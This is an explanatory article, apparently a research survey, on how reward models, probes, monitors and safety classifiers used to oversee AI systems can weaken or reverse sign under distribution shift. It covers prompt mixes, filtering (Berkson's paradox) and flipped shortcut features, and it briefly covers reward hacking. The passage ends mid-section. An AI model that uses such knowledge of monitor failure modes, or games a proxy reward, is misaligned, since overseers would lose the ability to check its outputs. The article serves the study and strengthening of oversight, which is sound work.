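# When oversight signals reverse sign under distribution shift

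## What does it mean for an oversight signal to reverse sign?

An oversight signal is a score that people use to judge, train or monitor an AI system when they cannot check every output themselves. The score stands in for a property they care about, called the target, such as whether an answer is correct or a request is harmful. Developers build the signal on one set of inputs and outputs, confirm that higher scores go with higher values of the target on that set, and then apply the signal to other kinds of data. The signal reverses sign when this positive association becomes negative on the new data. Higher-scoring answers then tend to be worse, so choosing between answers by score gives worse results than choosing at random.

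Reward models are the most widely used signals of this sort. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response's quality. Evaluation metrics do nearly the same job, except that developers use metrics to find a model's weaknesses and reward models to train it (Gehrmann, 2025, *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*). Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled with which one a rater preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores, so training amounts to logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

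Suppose a tenant asks how long a landlord may keep a deposit, and a language model drafts two answers. Answer A gives the right deadline and answer B gives a wrong one. A reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a rater would prefer A, and a system that picks the higher-scoring answer would show the tenant A. Adding 100 to both scores would not change that choice.

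Other oversight signals come from probes, monitors and safety classifiers. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal state as input. The simplest version, described in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), is a linear classifier fitted to the vector of activations the network computes at a chosen layer. Probes need little extra compute because the network has to compute the activations anyway. A monitor checks a system while it runs. It may be a second language model that reads the first one's actions or its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can work far better than reading actions and outputs alone. A safety classifier sorts requests or responses into harmful and harmless, usually by comparing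 a score with a threshold.

These categories overlap in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that serve as safety classifiers for Google's Gemini and pass uncertain cases to a language model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and finally human responders.

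### Weaker, absent or reversed

The reference distribution is the range of inputs and outputs on which developers built and validated the signal. Any claim about the signal's quality applies only to that range. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes this limit explicit by assuming only that a reward model is accurate on typical outputs of one reference model. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) split a standard benchmark for reward models into subsets and found high agreement with the reference preferences on code but lower agreement on adversarial, refusal and safety-related pairs, a difference that a single accuracy figure for the model hides.

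A new distribution can differ in topic, length, which model wrote the answers, or whether somebody is trying to fool the signal. For instance, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones.

Under distribution shift, the association between an oversight signal and the behaviour it tracks usually weakens without reversing. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a deception probe moved to three new settings scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained directly on those settings scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the activations still contained the information, but the old probe was reading the wrong direction in them. A weak signal can be nearly useless without being reversed. The five deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours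 in Large Language Models* (2026) all scored above chance on unfamiliar data, between 0.571 and 0.722. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest cases, they caught only 2% to 8% of deceptive ones.

The association can also vanish. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored responses with six reward models and compared each prompt's average score with its average human rating. The correlation across prompts ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. When they replaced every prompt with one generic instruction and left the responses unchanged, it fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

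An oversight signal has reversed sign when its association with the property it is meant to track is reliably negative. A score slightly below chance on a small sample is weak evidence of reversal, because a signal that has lost all association will also score below chance about half the time.

### Measuring the sign

Two measures recur in the literature. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the signal gives the higher score to the response that is truly better; chance is 50%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when each case either has the target property or lacks it. It is the probability that a random case with the property scores above a random case without it, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5, and an AUROC below 0.5 means the signal is reversed.

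A judge's measured accuracy can depend on how ties are counted. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a language model grade answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 distinct grades. The judge ordered 67.6% of pairs correctly when neither the grades nor the reference labels tied. Counting each unresolved tie as a coin toss lowered that figure to 55.2%.

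For a binary signal, the common measures give the same sign. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of positive and negative cases that the signal flags, and *c* and *d* the corresponding numbers that it does not flag. The association is positive exactly when *ad* > *bc*, or equivalently when the true positive rate (the share of positives flagged) exceeds the false positive rate (the share of negatives flagged). Youden's index, J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and the AUROC is (1 + J)/2.

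With graded scores, the difference in means and the AUROC can disagree about the signal's direction. For example, if three positive cases score 1, 1 and 10, and three negative cases all score 2, the positives average 4 and the negatives 2, so the signal has the correct sign by the means. But the positive case scores higher in only three of the nine possible positive-negative pairs, the ones that include the 10. The AUROC is therefore 1/3, which is below 1/2, so the signal is reversed by that measure.

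The same scores can be good for catching the single most extreme case but bad for ranking ordinary cases, so two measures can disagree about whether a signal has reversed without either being wrong. A report of a reversal therefore has to state its measure and the chance level on that measure. *Monitoring Monitorability*, for example, grades monitors by the product of the true positive and true negative rates. A random monitor scores 0.25 on this measure, so a score of 0.4 is above chance and would not indicate a reversal.

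### Why reversal is worse than noise

Go back to the two answers about the deposit, and let their quality differ by D. If the signal picks the better answer with probability *a*, the expected quality of the pick is that of the worse answer plus *a*D. A random pick gets the worse answer's quality plus 0.5D. The gain from using the signal is the difference:

gain = (*a* − 0.5)D

Suppose a signal is used to choose between two options whose values differ by D = 10 points. A signal that is right 70% of the time gains an average of 2 points per choice over picking at random. One that is right 50% of the time gains nothing, and only the effort of computing it is wasted. One that is right 30% of the time loses an average of 2 points per choice, and the loss grows with D.

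Over many pairs, we have to sum the gain pair by pair, because *a* and D may be related. Often *a* rises with D, which helps. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two answers directly, on pairs it had tied when grading each answer separately, accuracy rose from 66.3% where the answers were close in quality to 94.1% where they were far apart. The opposite pattern is dangerous, because a signal that is right on the 80% of pairs where D is 1 and wrong on the 20% where D is 10 has a pairwise accuracy of 80% but an average gain of −0.6.

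Training on a reversed signal compounds the damage. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model samples several answers to a prompt, an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong, and an update makes the answers with above-average marks more likely. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer. In the simplest version of their analysis it changes at the rate

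d*p*/d*t* = −η (J/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the marks. Everything on the right except J is positive, so J alone fixes the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is below zero they take over, and more training makes things worse. Rad and colleagues checked the prediction by corrupting the rewards of a small language model that was learning to write Python, and its accuracy on held-out problems improved or decayed according to the sign of J.

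Noise that leaves J positive is fairly harmless by comparison. In a single-seed sweep, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) raised the checker's false positive and false negative rates together from 5% to 40%, and the peak test reward fell only from 0.892 to 0.851. The weak test suites that developers actually use also seem to fall well inside the region where J is positive, according to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which found no increase in wrong answers during training. The theory assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, a simplification that *Checking the Checkers* (2026) also states for its own version of the model. If a checker fails on one type of problem, J can be positive overall but negative for that type.

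A reversed signal is more useful than a noisy one if the reversal is known and uniform, because flipping the scores repairs it. Flipping turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8 but leaves an AUROC of 0.5 unchanged. This rarely helps in practice because both conditions are hard to meet. Suppose the reward model picks the right answer on 70% of deposit questions from England and 30% of those from Scotland, with equal numbers from each. Overall accuracy is 50%, the same as noise, and flipping every score leaves it there. Flipping only the Scottish scores would raise it to 70%, but the developer would have to know that the signal reverses for Scottish questions. Even when a reversal would be uniform, a developer who thinks accuracy is equally likely to be 70% or 30% can expect 50% whether or not they flip the scores.

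### Across inputs, within one input, and under optimisation

A signal can have one sign across different inputs and the opposite sign among answers to a single input. For example, an easy question might have two answers of quality 8 and 9, and a hard question two answers of quality 2 and 3. If a reward model scores the first pair 9 and 8 and the second pair 3 and 2, score and quality correlate at 0.95 over all four answers, but the model scores the worse answer higher on each question. Statisticians call this association reversal, or Simpson's paradox.

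A causal graph shows where the 0.95 comes from. It has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. Here one arrow runs from question difficulty to answer quality, and another from difficulty to the score. Difficulty is a confounder, a variable that influences both signal and target, and it makes the two move together even if neither affects the other. Comparing answers to the same question holds difficulty fixed and so removes its contribution. Holding a variable fixed can also create an association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) explains that two independent causes of a common effect typically become associated when one looks only at cases with a given value of that effect. Keeping only the answers that passed a filter can create an association in this way, which is called a selection effect.

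The two comparisons give different results for real signals, though usually without a change of sign. Landesberg tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Choosing the judge's favourite answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, but these differences don't help anyone choose among answers to the same prompt.

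Comparisons between responses to different prompts matter when filtering a large pool of responses for training data. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the rankings within that prompt, and a Bradley–Terry fit doesn't determine the constant, but it can change which responses pass the filter. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger model size, the models without this information had higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%) but kept a set of responses that human raters had scored 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model that is good at comparing responses to the same prompt may therefore not be good at comparing responses across prompts.

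Neither correlation determines what happens to the target when somebody optimises the signal. Correlation describes what to expect when one observes a high score. Optimisation is closer to what the causal literature calls an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and removes the influence of its usual causes. If scores and quality rise together only because some questions are easy, raising the score on a hard question does not improve the answer.

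*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when a proxy reward correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy (the system before optimisation), but optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did. In one of the paper's cases, a few autonomous cars influence the flow of traffic among human drivers. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but the correlation breaks down once a learning algorithm maximises speed, and commutes end up longer than before. A closely related problem in medicine is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a marker of health but harms the patient.

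Optimisation moves a system away from the reference distribution, and researchers often measure how far with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, this is the average of ln(P/Q) over outputs drawn from P, measured in nats, and it is zero when the two are identical. Developers who train language models on human preferences commonly subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the trained model near its starting point. If the model at first gives answers A and B equal probability, and training moves it to 90% A and 10% B, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. The divergence is the same if training instead moves it to 10% A and 90% B, favouring the answer with the wrong deadline. The penalty therefore limits how far a reversed signal can move the model, but doesn't determine which answer the model moves towards.

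## Can a change in which inputs arrive reverse the sign by itself?

A change in which inputs arrive can reverse the sign by itself. A signal can keep the same relation to its target within each kind of input and still reverse overall when the proportions of those kinds change. Filtering which outputs people see can also turn a positive association negative. In both cases, the signal computes the same scores as before.

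### Easy and hard prompts

Suppose a reward model scores every answer either high or low, and every prompt is either easy or hard. Hard prompts draw long, elaborate answers, which the reward model tends to score high. It gives high scores to 80% of the answers to hard prompts and 30% of the answers to easy ones. Within each kind of prompt, the score is useful because high-scored answers are correct ten percentage points more often than low-scored ones.

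| Prompts | Share scored high | Correct, if scored high | Correct, if scored low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 30% | 95% | 85% |
| Hard only | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| 2% hard | 31% | 92% | 85% |
| 50% hard | 55% | 55% | 73% |

A developer who validates the reward model on a set with 2% hard prompts finds that high-scored answers are correct 92% of the time and low-scored answers 85%. If half of the prompts users then send are hard, high-scored answers are correct 55% of the time and low-scored answers 73%. The AUROC over all answers falls from 0.57 to 0.41, although it stays at 0.60 among easy prompts and 0.53 among hard ones.

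The covariance of two variables has the same sign as their correlation, and for any grouping G it splits exactly into two parts:

Cov(S, Y) = E[Cov(S, Y | G)] + Cov(E[S | G], E[Y | G])

S is 1 for a high score and 0 for a low one, and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term on the right is the average association between S and Y within the groups. The second is the association between the groups' average S and average Y.

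With a two-valued score, the covariance inside a group equals the share scored high, times the share scored low, times the gap in accuracy. That gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.021 for easy prompts and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.016 for hard ones. Between the groups, the share scored high rises from 0.30 to 0.80 while the share correct falls from 0.88 to 0.38. If a fraction *h* of prompts are hard, the between-group term is *h*(1 − *h*) × 0.50 × (−0.50), so the total is

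0.021(1 − *h*) + 0.016*h* − 0.25*h*(1 − *h*)

This expression is positive when *h* is 0, turns negative at about 9% hard prompts, and turns positive again at about 93%. The between-group term is zero at both ends because a set with only one kind of prompt has no differences between kinds. So the reward model passes a test on only easy prompts and a test on only hard prompts, but fails on an even mixture.

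### What the mix has to look like

On the even mix, the reward model shows an association reversal. Under Samuels's 1993 definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, this occurs when every subgroup has the same type of association (positive, negative or zero) and the whole population has a different type. The definition includes associations that vanish when the subgroups are pooled and associations that appear only when they are pooled. It compares one population with its parts, whereas an oversight signal reverses between two populations. An association reversal that is present in the new population but absent from the reference population makes the oversight signal reverse between them.

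A theorem by Lindley and Novick (1981), which Mittal extended in 1991, restricts where this can happen. If the association is negative in both of two groups and positive overall, group membership must be related to both variables in the same direction. If the association is positive in both groups and negative overall, as with the prompts, the two directions must be opposite. Hard prompts raise the score and lower the accuracy. This follows from the covariance split, because only a negative between-group term can outweigh a positive within-group term, and the between-group term is zero if the groups have the same average score or the same average accuracy.

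A benchmark with one good and one bad answer to every prompt cannot show an association reversal across prompts, because every prompt has the same share of good answers. The signal could still reverse on a natural mix.

*Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) sets out Blyth's 1972 explanation of the reversal, which uses weighted averages. The overall accuracy of high-scored answers is a weighted average of 95% on easy prompts and 40% on hard ones. For low-scored answers, the figures are 85% and 30%, so high-scored answers are ten points more accurate on both kinds of prompt. But when half the prompts are hard, hard prompts get 73% of the weight in the average for high-scored answers and only 22% in the average for low-scored ones, which makes high-scored answers less accurate overall. If the score were independent of difficulty, the weights would match and high-scored answers would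 keep their ten-point advantage.

Accuracies alone can sometimes rule out a reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a dataset row-homogeneous if the least accurate group of high-scored answers is still more accurate than the most accurate group of low-scored answers, or vice versa. No group sizes can then reverse the order. The example fails this test because high-scored answers to hard prompts are correct 40% of the time and low-scored answers to easy prompts 85% of the time. Mittal showed that whenever the test fails, some set of group sizes produces a reversal with the same accuracies.

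Those sizes include how many answers score high in each group, which a change in the mix of prompts leaves alone. For two groups with within-group covariances *w*₁ and *w*₂, let the average scores differ by Δ*s* and the average accuracies by Δ*y*, in opposite directions. Dividing the total covariance by *h*(1 − *h*) and minimising over *h* gives the condition for some mix to reverse a positive association:

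|Δ*s* Δ*y*| > (√*w*₁ + √*w*₂)²

In the example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is about 0.07. If the reward model gave high scores to only 45% of answers to hard prompts, the left side would drop to 0.080 and the right side would rise to 0.091, so no mix of easy and hard prompts could reverse the sign.

Pavlides and Perlman (2009) estimated how often reversals occur by filling tables of two groups, two scores and two outcomes with random probabilities and counting the reversals. *Association and Simpson conversion in 2 × 2 × 2 contingency tables* (2018) reports that the rate is 1 in 60 if all sets of eight probabilities are equally likely, and that Pavlides and Perlman's paper includes a proof of this by Hadjicostas. The rate depends on the distribution. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*, compare that figure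 with 2.67% under the Jeffreys prior, which makes lopsided tables more likely, and obtain 4.29% under a prior that favours them further. A reversal can occur only when the groups agree in sign, which happens in half of all random tables, so even the lowest estimate amounts to 1 in 30 of those tables.

These rates are poor guides to any particular signal because difficulty is not a grouping picked at random. It lowers accuracy almost by definition, which satisfies one of the two relations the theorem requires. The other holds if difficulty also raises the score. If it does so as strongly as in the example, a share of hard prompts drawn at random between 0 and 100% would reverse the sign 84% of the time.

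### How much of a measured association comes from the mix

For some signals, nearly all of it. AUROC splits in much the same way as covariance, and Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, uses the split to examine probes that predict early on whether a language model's attempt at a maths problem will succeed. If λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem, then

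pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

Most published tests of such probes use one attempt per problem, which makes λ zero. Bulut took a public set of 128 problems with 256 attempts at each and rebuilt a probe that reads the network's state four tokens into an attempt. The probe scored 0.849 on a pooled sample but 0.496 on the 22 problems where outcomes varied enough to compare attempts at the same problem, so it was mostly measuring how hard the problem was. The success rate of other attempts at the same problem, which uses no information from the attempt itself, scored 0.873 on 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1.

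Pooling also hides weak within-question performance when attempts are plentiful. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested the logit gap, a measure of how certain a model is of the tokens it writes. The measure ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 58.3% of the time when both answered the same question, and 80.1% of the time when they answered different questions. Different-question pairs made up 99% of all pairs, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799. If the different-question figure fell to 45% on a new set of questions, the pooled AUROC would also fall to about 0.45, which is below chance, even if the measure still ranked attempts at the same question as well as before.

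Some signals do carry information about individual answers. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a correctness probe scored about 0.65 for one model and 0.64 for another among answers to the same question. Both scores are well above chance, although the probe did worse within questions than overall on every dataset.

Language can have the same effect as difficulty. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared models' confidence with the faithfulness of their written reasoning, meaning how much their answers depended on it. The correlation was −0.97 across languages but −0.01 within a language. Someone who used confidence to judge how faithful individual answers were would be measuring which language each answer was in. This counts as an association reversal under Samuels's definition, because pooling the languages produces an association that no single language has.

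Actual sign changes are rarer. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) tried to predict from a model's internal representations when extra computation would help it with African-language text. One statistic, effective rank, had a correlation of +0.050 with the change in correctness across all languages together and −0.027 within languages, both too small to matter much. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found a larger reversal when it measured how directly a model's internal states travel while it reasons. On competitive programming problems, the median correlation between directness and difficulty across six reasoning models was −0.73, but it became +0.41 after correcting for the length of the reasoning. These results show that sizeable reversals occur inside language models, but neither study used its measure to judge answers, so they don't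 show how often oversight signals reverse. There is much stronger evidence for the weaker claim that the mix of prompts can account for most of a signal's apparent quality.

### Which association to trust

*Simpson's Paradox: A Singularity of Statistical and Inductive Inference* (Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay, 2021) reproduces an example in which Lindley and Novick interpret the same numbers in two ways. In the first, 50% of 40 treated patients recover, compared with 40% of 40 untreated patients. But among men the recovery rate is 60% with treatment and 70% without, and among women it is 20% with treatment and 30% without. A doctor should withhold the treatment, since it goes with worse results for both men and women. In the second, the treated and untreated patients are replaced by white and black varieties of a plant, men and women by tall and short plants, and recovery by a high yield. A farmer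 should sow the white variety, because the variety affects how tall the plants grow and the farmer harvests the whole crop.

The two cases have identical data but call for opposite advice, so no statistic computed from the data can decide between them. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, argues that the causal graph does. Under his back-door criterion, to estimate the effect of X on Y, one should condition on variables that X does not influence and that block every path between X and Y beginning with an arrow into X. Sex qualifies because it influences both who gets the treatment and who recovers, but height does not because the variety influences it. Pearl also gives a theorem that rules out the paradox when an action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. If such an action raises the probability of an event in every subgroup, it must also raise it in the whole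 population.

Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay object that the causal graph has to be assumed because the data cannot supply it, and they point to reversals with no causal content, such as coloured poker chips drawn from hats on two tables. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan question the causal arrows in the standard example, because a patient's sex need not influence the choice of treatment. They instead assume an unobserved common cause and prove that, if every variable has two values, conditioning on that cause always gives the same direction as the subgroups do. This is no longer guaranteed when the cause has three or more values, as prompt difficulty surely does.

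Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, consider the poker-chip type of objection logically sound but think it matters little in practice, because it relies on coincidences that are rare in large samples. Their own objection is that even reversals that call for a causal analysis can arise without confounding, for instance from accidental associations in small samples or from causes that analysts have grouped badly. The small-sample case is the relevant one for an oversight signal, because an evaluation with a few dozen hard prompts can produce a reversal by chance.

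Both associations may also be correct, as answers to different questions. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compared Chinese data from February 2020 with Italian data from early March. In every age group, a smaller share of confirmed cases died in Italy than in China, but the share across all ages was larger in Italy because most Italian cases were in people aged 60 or over. A 55-year-old who wants to know where the disease is more dangerous needs the rate for their age, while someone predicting how many of a country's confirmed cases will die needs the overall rate.

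Oversight signals fit this last pattern well. People usually use scores to choose among existing answers, and rarely intervene to set a score the way a doctor sets a treatment. So it matters which comparisons the choice involves, and Pearl's proviso about subgroup sizes distinguishes the two main uses.

Choosing among several answers to the same prompt does not change the mix of prompts. Suppose each prompt in the example has one high-scored and one low-scored answer, with the accuracies in the table. On an even mix of prompts, always choosing the high-scored answer gives 67.5% correct answers, and always choosing the low-scored one gives 57.5%. The result of this selection depends on the association between score and correctness within prompts, not on the reversed pooled figure.

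Applying a single threshold to all prompts does change the mix of prompts among the answers kept. On the same even mix, 63% of all answers are correct. Of the answers that score high, 73% come from hard prompts and only 55% are correct, so a developer who discards every low-scored answer ends up with worse data than one who discards nothing. The result depends on the association between score and correctness pooled across all prompts. Most monitors and safety classifiers use one threshold for all traffic, which exposes them to changes in the mix that would not affect a reward model choosing among answers to one prompt.

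Score differences between prompts can reflect real differences in response quality, so they are not always contamination. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed these differences from the scores of six reward models by subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of separately generated answers. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged. When they then kept the top 30% of all responses, the average human rating of the kept set fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The subtraction had replaced between 23% and 50% of the kept responses with lower-rated ones. In that dataset, prompts with higher average scores tended to have better responses, so the between-group term was helping. The same term can hurt on a different mix of prompts, and only labels from that mix can show whether it does.

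The "easy" category contains many prompts, some easier than others, and the association across all of them may differ from the association among answers to any one prompt. Pearl describes a graph in which adjusting for each additional variable reverses the association again. The decision determines which variables to hold fixed, namely those that are the same for all the options being compared. For a choice among answers to a single prompt, that means the prompt itself, with all its properties, measured or not.

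### Filters that turn a positive association negative

Reviewers usually see the system outputs that an earlier check passed or flagged, rather than a random sample. If that check depends on both the signal and the target, it can reverse the association between them in the outputs reviewers see.

This selection effect is named after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in 1946. In Pearl's example, someone tosses two fair coins and learns that at least one came up tails. If the first shows heads, the second must be tails. In a causal graph, arrows from both coins point to the variable "at least one tails", and a variable where two arrows meet is called a collider. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines Berkson's paradox as a spurious association induced by conditioning on a collider. Dong and colleagues call the same structure collider bias.

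This collider effect is related to the arithmetic of easy and hard prompts. In one example from Simpson's 1951 paper, half of the court cards in a pack are red, and so are half of the plain cards. But plain cards are more often red than court cards among the dirty cards (8 of 13 against 4 of 7), and also among the clean ones. Pearl notes that dirtiness is a common effect of whether a card is red and whether it is a court card. Splitting the pack by dirtiness creates the association, and the whole pack gives the sensible answer that there is none.

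How strong must a filter be to flip a signal that works? Let X be the score and Y the quality of an output, both standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 and jointly normal with correlation *r*. The filter keeps outputs with a high total X + Y. Write U = X + Y and V = X − Y. Then:

- U has variance 2(1 + *r*), and V has variance 2(1 − *r*).
- The covariance of U and V is Var(X) − Var(Y) = 0. For jointly normal variables this means that U and V are independent, so a filter on U leaves V's variance alone.
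- The covariance of X and Y is always (Var(U) − Var(V))/4.

Keeping only high values of U shrinks its variance to some fraction *k* of what it was. The covariance among the survivors is therefore ((1 + *r*)*k* − (1 − *r*))/2, which is negative exactly when

*r* < (1 − *k*)/(1 + *k*)

If the filter keeps the top half of a normal distribution, *k* is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, and the association turns negative if *r* was below about 0.47. A stricter filter leaves less variance in the total, so the association turns negative at higher values of *r* too.

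| Outputs kept | Variance of the total left (*k*) | Sign turns negative if *r* was below | *r* = 0.3 becomes | *r* = 0.6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.36 | 0.47 | −0.19 | +0.18 |
| Top tenth | 0.17 | 0.71 | −0.52 | −0.19 |
| Top hundredth | 0.10 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.44 |

A signal whose correlation with quality is 0.6 would be good by the standards of most reward models. The correlation stays positive among the top half of outputs but turns negative among the top tenth, so tightening a release threshold is enough to reverse it. Intuitively, an output that barely clears the threshold must have high quality if its score is poor, and a high score if its quality is poor.

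Real filters are unlikely to weight score and quality equally. Suppose the filter is any normal variable that correlates *a* with the score and *b* with the quality. The covariance between score and quality among the outputs it keeps is *r* − (1 − *k*)*ab*. With *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.7 and the top tenth kept, the sign reverses for any positive *r* below about 0.35. If the filter uses only the score, then *a* = 1 and *b* = *r*, and the covariance shrinks to *kr*. Under these assumptions, a threshold on the signal alone therefore weakens the association but cannot reverse it. To reverse it, the filter needs other information about the target, such as a second checker's result, a user's complaint or an earlier look by a human. The thresholds will differ for scores that are far from normal.

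This could mislead a team that uses a monitor. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 requests are harmful. The monitor flags 30% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. Independently of the flags, somebody complains about 40% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers examine every request that drew a flag or a complaint.

Over all traffic the monitor works: 25% of flagged requests are harmful, against 8% of unflagged ones. The reviewers' files give the opposite impression. They hold 1,200 flagged requests, of which 25% are harmful, and 361 unflagged ones, of which 78% are, because an unflagged request gets into the files only through a complaint. The monitor's AUROC is 0.60 on the traffic and 0.30 in the files. (If reviewers labelled only flagged requests, the files would contain nothing to compare them with, which is a separate difficulty.)

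Both numbers are valid, and which one to use again depends on the decision. If reviewers cannot review every file and want to open the worst cases first, they should start with the unflagged ones, because among the requests that reach them, those are more likely to be harmful. But 0.30 is the wrong figure for deciding whether to keep the monitor running on incoming traffic. Inverting the monitor because of it would flag 90% of harmless requests and only 70% of harmful ones.

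## What if the signal relies on a feature whose link to the target flips?

A signal can reverse if it relies on a feature that correlates positively with the target on the reference distribution but negatively on new inputs. This can happen even if the mix of inputs stays the same and nobody filters the outputs. Whether the signal reverses depends on how much other evidence it uses and how strong the negative correlation is.

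### A model with two features

Suppose a reward model scores legal answers, such as the ones about the tenant's deposit, on two features. The content feature is how well the stated rule agrees with the law, and its link to correctness is the same everywhere. The other is how many sections of the law the answer cites. This is a shortcut feature, meaning it predicts correctness on the reference distribution but need not do so elsewhere. Length and style can also be shortcut features in real reward models.

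Let Y be 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with both equally common. The content feature C and the shortcut Z are

C = *u*Y + noise

Z = *av*Y + noise

where the noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. The multiplier *a* is 1 on the reference distribution and can take other values on new data. The signal-to-noise ratio of a feature is its squared mean divided by the variance of its noise, so on the reference distribution it is *u*² for the content and *v*² for the shortcut.

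The linear score that best separates right from wrong answers on the reference distribution is S = *u*C + *v*Z. On new data, right answers have an average score of *u*² + *av*² and wrong answers have the negative of that. The signal therefore reverses when

*a* < −*u*²/*v*²

The gap between the scores of a random right answer and a random wrong one is normal, with mean 2(*u*² + *av*²) and variance 2(*u*² + *v*²). The AUROC is the probability that this gap is positive:

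AUROC = Φ(√2 (*u*² + *av*²)/√(*u*² + *v*²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.25 for the content and 1 for the citations, the AUROC is 0.94 on the reference distribution. It falls to 0.62 if citations become unrelated to correctness (*a* = 0), to 0.5 at *a* = −0.25, and to 0.17 if citations oppose correctness as strongly as they used to support it (*a* = −1). A score that used only the content would have an AUROC of 0.76 in every case.

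So a signal weakens when its shortcut stops tracking the target, but it reverses only when the shortcut is wrong more often than right. At *a* = 0 the citations add only noise, which lowers the AUROC below the 0.76 that the content would give by itself, but the content keeps the sign positive. If citations keep their full strength on every answer but point the right way on some and the wrong way on others, the signal reverses only when more than about 62% point the wrong way.

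This conclusion depends on the noise in the two features being independent. Suppose the noise terms have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because long answers tend to score higher on both features. The best weights are then proportional to −0.3 for content and 0.6 for citations, because subtracting some of the content feature cancels the shared noise. The AUROC on the reference distribution is still 0.94, but the signal now reverses when *a* falls below 0.25, and at *a* = 0 the AUROC is 0.30. A signal that uses one feature to correct another can therefore reverse even when a shortcut disappears rather than flips, and this risk can't be detected from its validation score.

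### Coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known demonstration of a flipped shortcut, a toy problem in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They trained a small neural network to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They changed a random 25% of the labels, so a classifier that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Then they coloured every image red or green. The colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in another, but for only 10% of the test images.

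| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on coloured images | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Rule that uses only colour | 85% | 10% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

With access to colour, the network's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher in training and 56 points lower at test than without it. When shape and colour disagree on a training image, colour is more likely to be right, so no rule can be more accurate on the training distribution than one that uses only colour.

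The test shows that one flipped shortcut can push a network far below chance, but it doesn't show how often shortcuts flip in practice, because the experimenters chose the flip. A developer may also get little warning. Colour had a positive link to the label in both training sets, and the only clue was that the link was stronger in one than in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that people routinely destroy such clues by shuffling their data before splitting it into training and test sets. Shuffling the two training sets together would leave colour matching the label 85% of the time in both parts of the split. The training method they proposed penalises features whose best use differs between training sets, and it scored 66.9% at test.

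### Which links can change sign

Whether *a* can turn negative depends on why the feature and the target are correlated. At least three causal structures allow it.

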